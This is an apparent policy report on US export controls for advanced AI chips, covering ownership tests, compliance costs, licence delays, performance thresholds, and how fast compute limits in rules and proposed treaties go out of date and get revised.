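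An exporter can check a buyer's headquarters and ownership, usually from company registers. Because these facts describe the buyer, the same chip's control status can change when it changes hands. On a literal reading, either condition is enough, so a firm with its head office in Texas could qualify even if its owners live elsewhere. A separate requirement applies if the ultimate parent is in Macau or Group D:5, which gives such owners a reason to conceal their ownership through nominees.

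Ownership tests had already caused trouble before this rule. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials worried that Chinese companies had used overseas subsidiaries to acquire Nvidia's newest chips, and issued guidance to close the gap. In November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List over concerns that they were diverting AI chips to China. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) notes that the listing may still leave room for weaker products. The owners of the listed companies could also get around the listing by registering a new company.

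### What the controls cost

Official cost estimates mostly cover paperwork. In its rules, BIS usually assumes that a licence application takes about half an hour to complete, so the 100 extra applications a year it expected from the January 2026 policy would take about 50 hours. That figure leaves out legal work, the laboratory tests the policy requires and the sales companies lose while waiting for a licence.

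Waits for export licenses grew much longer in 2025. BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal year 2023. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck, and an American official called it the longest backlog in more than thirty years. Approval does not guarantee a sale. After the American government agreed to license the H20, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, partly because Chinese authorities were discouraging purchases. In February 2026 Nvidia said that American officials had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that it had not yet earned any revenue from them.

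Outsiders can't easily measure the delays. One company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to publish figures on applications that were pending, returned without action or approved with restrictive conditions. BIS replied in 2023 that, with limited exceptions, the law requires it to keep such information confidential unless release is in the national interest.

Most of the other evidence comes from companies with products to sell. In 2023 one of them told BIS that the agency's 2022 rules affected tens of millions of components and other items, each of which needed marking or analysis. The complaint was partly justified, because the 2022 text also covered any other listed item that met the chip thresholds, so exporters had to check products in unrelated entries. In 2023 BIS named nine specific entries instead.

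Loss figures in company filings are more reliable than those in lobbying, since a company that misleads its investors can be sued. Besides its $4.5 billion charge for the H20, Nvidia reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of the chips that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. AMD warned of charges of up to $800 million for a similar chip. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, estimated in October 2025 that a new ownership test would cost it $600 million of revenue in its next fiscal year. The test extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list, and the government suspended it that November.

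But a chipmaker that loses a sale to China can sometimes sell to another customer instead. Nvidia's annual revenue rose from $27 billion to $130.5 billion in the two fiscal years after the first chip rule, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make. The H20 caused such a large charge because Nvidia had built it only for China. The shortage has continued. Two of Reuters' sources expected that from 2027 Nvidia would use much of its capacity at TSMC for Rubin, its next data-centre platform, so every RTX PRO 5500 it makes for China may use factory time that another customer would pay for.

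Independent research has also found costs, although from a different kind of control. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani and colleagues, some of them economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export restrictions. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to the market, a combined loss of some $130 billion. The researchers did not find that suppliers replaced the lost customers with new ones in friendly countries. Most of these suppliers did not have a waiting list of buyers as Nvidia did, so their experience may be a better guide to what a control costs in an ordinary market.

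In a 2020 study commissioned by the American semiconductor industry's trade association, the Boston Consulting Group predicted that a complete ban on sales to China would cost US chip companies 37 per cent of their revenue. The actual controls were much narrower and the AI boom followed, so Nvidia's growth doesn't show whether that forecast was right.

Chinese companies have responded partly by buying from domestic suppliers. According to 정, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have decided to move some of next year's budget for Nvidia products and computing services to Chinese chips. Short supply limits this shift for now, and Huawei's rotating chairman said in September 2026 that his company was restricting foreign sales because it could not meet demand in China. An American seller can fairly claim that the controls encourage its competitors, but the controls have not yet produced one that can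 take over most of its sales.

Sellers and buyers also try to influence which items are controlled. *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes a statement in which Nvidia blamed both China's limits on imports and "outdated" American controls that cover gaming products released nearly half a decade ago. The table supports the point about gaming cards, since the RTX 4090 remains listed, but Nvidia has an obvious interest in making it.

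A congressional committee found that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance had given edits and feedback, through Nvidia, on proposed US conditions for selling them Nvidia chips in early 2026, according to The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026). Officials need companies' knowledge to write definitions that fit real products, but the companies that know the most usually gain from loose definitions.

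### Whether AI items can be listed cleanly

The best chips support the case for a clean list because there are few of them, a handful of companies make them, and hardly anyone buys one for personal use. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the price of a B300 at almost five times that of the top server processors from Intel and AMD. The B300's TPP is about eight times that of the RTX 5090. With a threshold of 10,000 TPP, BIS could list the H100, the H200 and the B300 and leave out every gaming card, workstation card and car computer mentioned here, regardless of how companies marketed them.

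This argument assumes that the danger comes from the best chips and that weaker ones are poor substitutes. That is fairly sound for training the largest models, because slow links and small memories waste much of a weaker chip's speed. It is much less sound for inference, as the orders for the RTX PRO 5500 show. A limit of 10,000 TPP would also free the A100 and the L4 from control, so officials who worry about inference would have to leave many chips that concern them uncontrolled in order to get a clear threshold.

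Critics of control lists point out that a B300 has a TPP of 56,000 whether it is used to choose advertisements, study medical scans or help design a weapon. They argue that most of the chips a list stops would have done ordinary work, and that a more precise formula cannot help because the difference lies in the customer's software and intentions. On this view, officials add the recommender exemption and the ownership tests once they discover that the list cannot separate the users they fear from the rest.

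That conclusion follows only if a list is supposed to separate harmless uses from dangerous ones. A government that wants to limit a rival's total computing power can reject this premise, because chips are interchangeable. Every chip that takes over a company's advertising work frees another for training models, so the government has a reason to restrict chips for both uses. BIS's country-wide limits on chips fit this reasoning, but its recommender exemption does not, since ByteDance could move its recommendations to rented H100s in Malaysia and use the chips it already owns in China for something else.

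## How fast the lists go out of date and how they are updated

A limit of 10,000 TPP would separate data-centre chips such as the H100 from gaming cards, but only temporarily. The TPP of Nvidia's best gaming card rose from 5,285 in October 2022 to about 6,700 in January 2025, roughly 11 per cent a year. At that rate, gaming cards will pass 10,000 in late 2028. If they had improved as fast as data-centre chips, they would have passed the limit before the end of 2025.

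### Why some limits must rise and others fall

When ordinary products reach a limit, officials have to raise it or start requiring licenses for goods they did not intend to control. This happened repeatedly with the old limits on computer speed.

Better training methods cause the opposite problem. Suppose a treaty prohibits training runs above a certain amount of compute because a larger run might produce a dangerous model. A few years later, developers may be able to make an equally dangerous model with less compute, and the treaty will allow it unless its members lower the limit.

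Manufacturers can also get around a limit without technical progress, by designing a product to fall just under it. Nvidia's A800 became public 31 days after the rule it was made to avoid. Changing the limit only gives designers a new target, so officials usually have to change what they measure.

Whether a limit should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. An export rule may be meant to preserve a lead, which is the gap between what a rival can buy and the best products available. If officials leave a chip limit unchanged, that gap widens and the rule covers more ordinary goods every year. A treaty meant to prevent a particular capability becomes more lenient every year if its limit on training compute stays the same.

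Some rules have both purposes. BIS meant entry 4E091 to keep the best model weights from both foreign militaries and terrorists. No single threshold could have done both for long. The threshold of 10^26 operations would have had to rise with the frontier to stay ahead of a military that trains its own models, but fall as training methods improved to keep a given weapons-making ability from terrorists.

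### How fast chips improve

The first three rows in the table come from the study of Nvidia's data-centre chips by Del Sozzo and colleagues. The row on large training runs combines two sources. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a rate of about 4 times a year over the last decade, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 5 times. The range in the last row is from *The Closing Window* (2026).

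| Measure | Change in one year | Change in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed of a chip | Up 62 per cent | 4.3 times |
| Memory bandwidth of a chip | Up 23 per cent | 1.8 times |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | Up 41 per cent | 2.8 times |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times | 64 to 125 times |
| Compute needed for a given capability | Falls 3-fold to 60-fold | Falls 27-fold to 216,000-fold |

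The estimates for chips depend on which chips each study includes. Epoch AI found that 16-bit speed grew by only 36 per cent a year, doubling every 2.3 years instead of every 1.4. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Epoch's broader sample of 170 devices, which gives more weight to rarely used ones. Their figure of 62 per cent is the better guide for a rule aimed mainly at Nvidia. The highest TPP among Nvidia's chips grew at the same rate, from 4,992 for the A100 in 2020 to 56,000 for the B300 in 2025.

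At this rate a fixed limit soon covers much smaller installations. Reaching the 12 million TPP limit in section 744.24, the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, takes about 2,400 A100s but only 214 B300s. If the trend continues, about 50 of the best chips will be enough in 2028, fewer than the 72 Nvidia now puts in a single rack.

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly on average, so a limit on it might last longer, but it can jump from one chip generation to the next. The ceiling of 6,500 GB/s in BIS's January 2026 review policy was 81 per cent of the B300's bandwidth, but it is only 30 per cent of the roughly 22,000 GB/s that Nvidia gives for Rubin, its next data-centre chip.

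### How fast training becomes more efficient

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, and *From AGI to ASI* cites a 2025 estimate of about 6. *From AGI to ASI* also warns that multiplying the separate growth rates to forecast overall progress compounds their errors.

To measure how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls, researchers first have to decide which models are equally capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models by estimated capability and, within each group, tracks the models that used less compute than any before them. It also measures how much capability rises over time for a given compute budget. A treaty body would need the first measurement to decide how far to lower a compute limit and the second to judge how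 capable a model the current limit allows.

The trend may also be less steady than a yearly rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the estimated gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and they learned to balance model size against the amount of training data (Chinchilla scaling). Nobody can predict when the next change of that size will come.

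Both changes save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so much of the measured progress may have come from growing compute budgets rather than a steady flow of new ideas. If so, a treaty that stopped those budgets from growing would also slow the progress that makes its limit outdated, and small training runs would gain less than the usual rates of progress imply. This is encouraging for the treaty proposals, but the evidence is about pretraining, not the methods that need less compute, such as those behind DeepSeek's R1 and the models distilled from it.

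### A limit of 10^24 FLOP after three years

Suppose a treaty prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years, it has fallen by a factor of 27. A developer who stays within the limit can then train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP three years earlier, slightly more than the estimated training compute for GPT-4. To keep the original effect, the members would have to divide the limit by 27.

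| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years | Limit with the original effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast because the highest published rate would have to continue for three years. But even the sixfold rate would lower the prohibition threshold below 10^22 FLOP, a level at which the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues now requires no report. At the threefold rate, an owner could reach the lowered threshold in about 27 days with 16 H100s, the most that the draft would let them keep outside inspection.

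The limit could be outdated before a treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could match that model while staying within the 10^24 FLOP limit after about 18 months at the threefold rate, or about five months at the sixtyfold rate. They expect that by the time governments adopt the limit, models trained at it will be more capable, perhaps much more.

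Koopmanschap and Barten warn that lowering the limit also makes it harder to find the computers that could break it. At the threefold rate, a forbidden training run that needs 10,000 H100s today, about the smallest number that satellites can reliably find, would need only 100 in a little over four years. If the owner could also get newer chips, improving at 62 per cent a year, the run would need only 100 of them in just under three years. *The Closing Window* describes an end point at which one consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model and limits on compute are probably no longer workable.

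### Who can change a limit, and how quickly

Governments can update a list in several ways, which differ in speed and in who has to agree.

| Method | Who decides | Example | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty amendment | The member states | Novichok nerve agents | 600 days from proposal to effect |
| Yearly consensus | Every Wassenaar member, each with a veto | Computer limit of 70 weighted teraflops | 15 months from agreement to effect in the United States |
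| Agency rule | BIS, or the officials who direct it | Section 744.24 | 4 days from release to effect |
| Letter to one company | The Commerce Department | Mythos and Fable | Effective the same day |
| Dated increase | BIS, years in advance | Transistor counts for foundries | None, once the date arrives |
| Link to the frontier | Whoever measures the frontier | The floor in 4E091 | Unknown, since BIS never used it |
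| Delegated power | The European Commission | 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act | Usually 3 to 6 months for objections |

BIS can act within days because the 2018 Act lets it issue a final rule without first asking for comments. The November 2026 rule, for example, is already in force while BIS takes comments on it.

Even with a fast procedure, an agency can take a long time to decide. BIS took 344 days to restrict the A800 after the chip became public, and 517 days to restrict the H20. The H20 delay was not much shorter than the whole Novichok amendment process, although BIS didn't need any other government's agreement. The delays came from the time officials took to notice a problem, agree on its importance and find a remedy.

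In October 2023 officials expected to update the chip rules at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS has changed the rules more often than that, mostly by revising licence policies, destinations and exemptions. The limits on TPP and performance density in 3A090 are the same as in 2023, although the TPP of Nvidia's best chip has risen from 15,824 to 56,000 since then.

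### Increases with dates attached

An agency can also schedule changes in advance. BIS did this in the foundry rule of January 2025 with its limit of 30 billion transistors for a chip package. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The explanation gives no figure for 2028, so on a literal reading the limit would drop back to 30 billion for that year, though BIS presumably meant 35 billion to continue.

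The planned increase is about 7 per cent a year from 2025 to 2029, far slower than the growth in AI chip performance. The slower pace makes sense because BIS wanted to allow for ordinary processors. It gave no increase to packages with high-bandwidth memory, which are much more likely to be AI chips. If BIS has kept the increases, they have mattered since November 2026 only to designers outside the countries affected by that month's rule.

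A company can plan a product around a published date, and officials don't have to repeat the debate each time. But an agency can change its dates. BIS postponed the April 2026 deadline for temporarily authorised designers four days before it arrived, so any company that had hurried to comply gained little.

The treaty proposals could use the same method in reverse, with a limit that falls by two-thirds each year unless members vote to stop it. If members disagreed, the limit would still fall, whereas under an ordinary amendment procedure an outdated limit would remain. The schedule would still depend on a forecast. If members planned for threefold annual progress and the true rate was sixfold, the limit would be eight times too high after three years. Developers would also have a reason to start large training runs just before each decrease.

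### Limits tied to the frontier

A limit can instead rise with the largest known training run. For example, a rule could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest so far. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a model that sets the record would remain covered for about 20 months. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule of this kind would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep growing.

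This suits a regulator that wants to watch the leading developers, or an export rule meant to preserve a lead. It requires someone to know how much compute the largest training run used, and companies often keep that secret. One company's training run could also change another's obligations, so officials would have to publish the current number. BIS had planned something similar for the 4E091 floor.

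A limit that rises with the frontier moves in the wrong direction for a treaty meant to prevent a dangerous capability. Aarne and Petrie nonetheless argue that international rules can probably focus on the moving frontier without defending a fixed limit on capability. More efficient methods help developers with the most compute too, so the largest models should stay ahead, and their owners can use them to defend against weaker ones.

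That argument depends on the defence working. A better model may help a government fix software before attackers find the flaws, but it is less clear that such a model could stop every small group from making a biological weapon. The argument also assumes that responsible developers are allowed to keep building stronger models. The draft from Scher and colleagues would make that unlawful for everyone, so members would have no growing lead to rely on.

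### Delegation to officials and technical bodies

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which an AI model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a change. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect without a new vote on the Act. The Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

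The Commission can also correct individual errors without changing the threshold. It can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria published in an annex, such as the model's size, test results and number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. BIS can also single out one product by letter, but it doesn't have to use published criteria.

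The Act does not settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. The threshold is a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This suggests the threshold should rise as those models improve. But if a model's danger depends on what it can do, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let models reach the same capabilities with less compute. The Commission will have to choose between these aims if it changes the figure, which was still 10^25 in Ansari's account of 2026.

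Scher and colleagues would also let governments change their treaty's thresholds after it takes effect. A technical body under the treaty's US-Chinese council would coordinate the restrictions. They want changes to need approval from as few parties as possible, so that the agreement stays flexible. Two governments can agree faster than Wassenaar's 42, but other members would have to accept limits set by their two strongest competitors. A dispute between the two could also block a decision to lower a threshold when it was most needed.

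Aarne and Petrie expect continual negotiation because no technical mechanism could force a country that makes its own chips to accept a new threshold. Governments could send updated rules to chips that already contain suitable security hardware. But they would still have to agree on which new chips must have that hardware, and a country that disagreed could make chips without it.

### What frequent changes cost

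A data centre or a new chip can take years to finish, so companies need to know which rules will apply by then. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, exporters were unsure which earlier requirements still applied. One requirement in doubt was the 2023 licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026, more than a year later, that it still applied, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

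BIS has also started and stopped rules at short notice. In November 2025 it suspended its new Entity List ownership test for a year, about six weeks after introducing it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect on 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, and extended it by only two months. Exporters therefore must be ready to trace the owners of thousands of customers under a rule that may return in January.

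Rapid drafting leads to mistakes. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a correction to entry 3A090 on 14 February 2025, 29 days after revising the entry. The bureau's December 2024 definition of advanced memory had lasted only 45 days.

Each revision also gives companies a chance to influence the limit. Morrison Foerster advises those affected by the November 2026 rule to consider raising concerns with BIS directly, through trade associations or in public comments. A company that loses sales to a low limit has a strong reason to lobby, while the benefits of a lower limit are spread across the public. Frequent revision is therefore more likely to push limits up than down. This may do little harm to an export rule that has to keep up with ordinary products, but it could ruin a treaty whose limit has to fall.

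Changing definitions cause the most difficulty for inspectors. If a limit falls during a six-month training run, inspectors need to know which figure applies, and a government accused of cheating could claim that it was following the old one. Inspectors also have to search for hidden chips again after each decrease, when they would otherwise have to find them only once. If members halve the permitted size of an undeclared cluster, inspectors have to find thousands of small clusters whose owners never had to report them.

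Aarne and Petrie suggest, as a partial solution, setting the threshold for registering data-centre chips fairly low from the start. They expect a registry to cost little, and inspectors could use it to find the chips if members later extend stricter rules to smaller clusters. Members could then keep the definition of a registered chip and the counting method unchanged for years, and revise only the limit on what owners may do with the chips.
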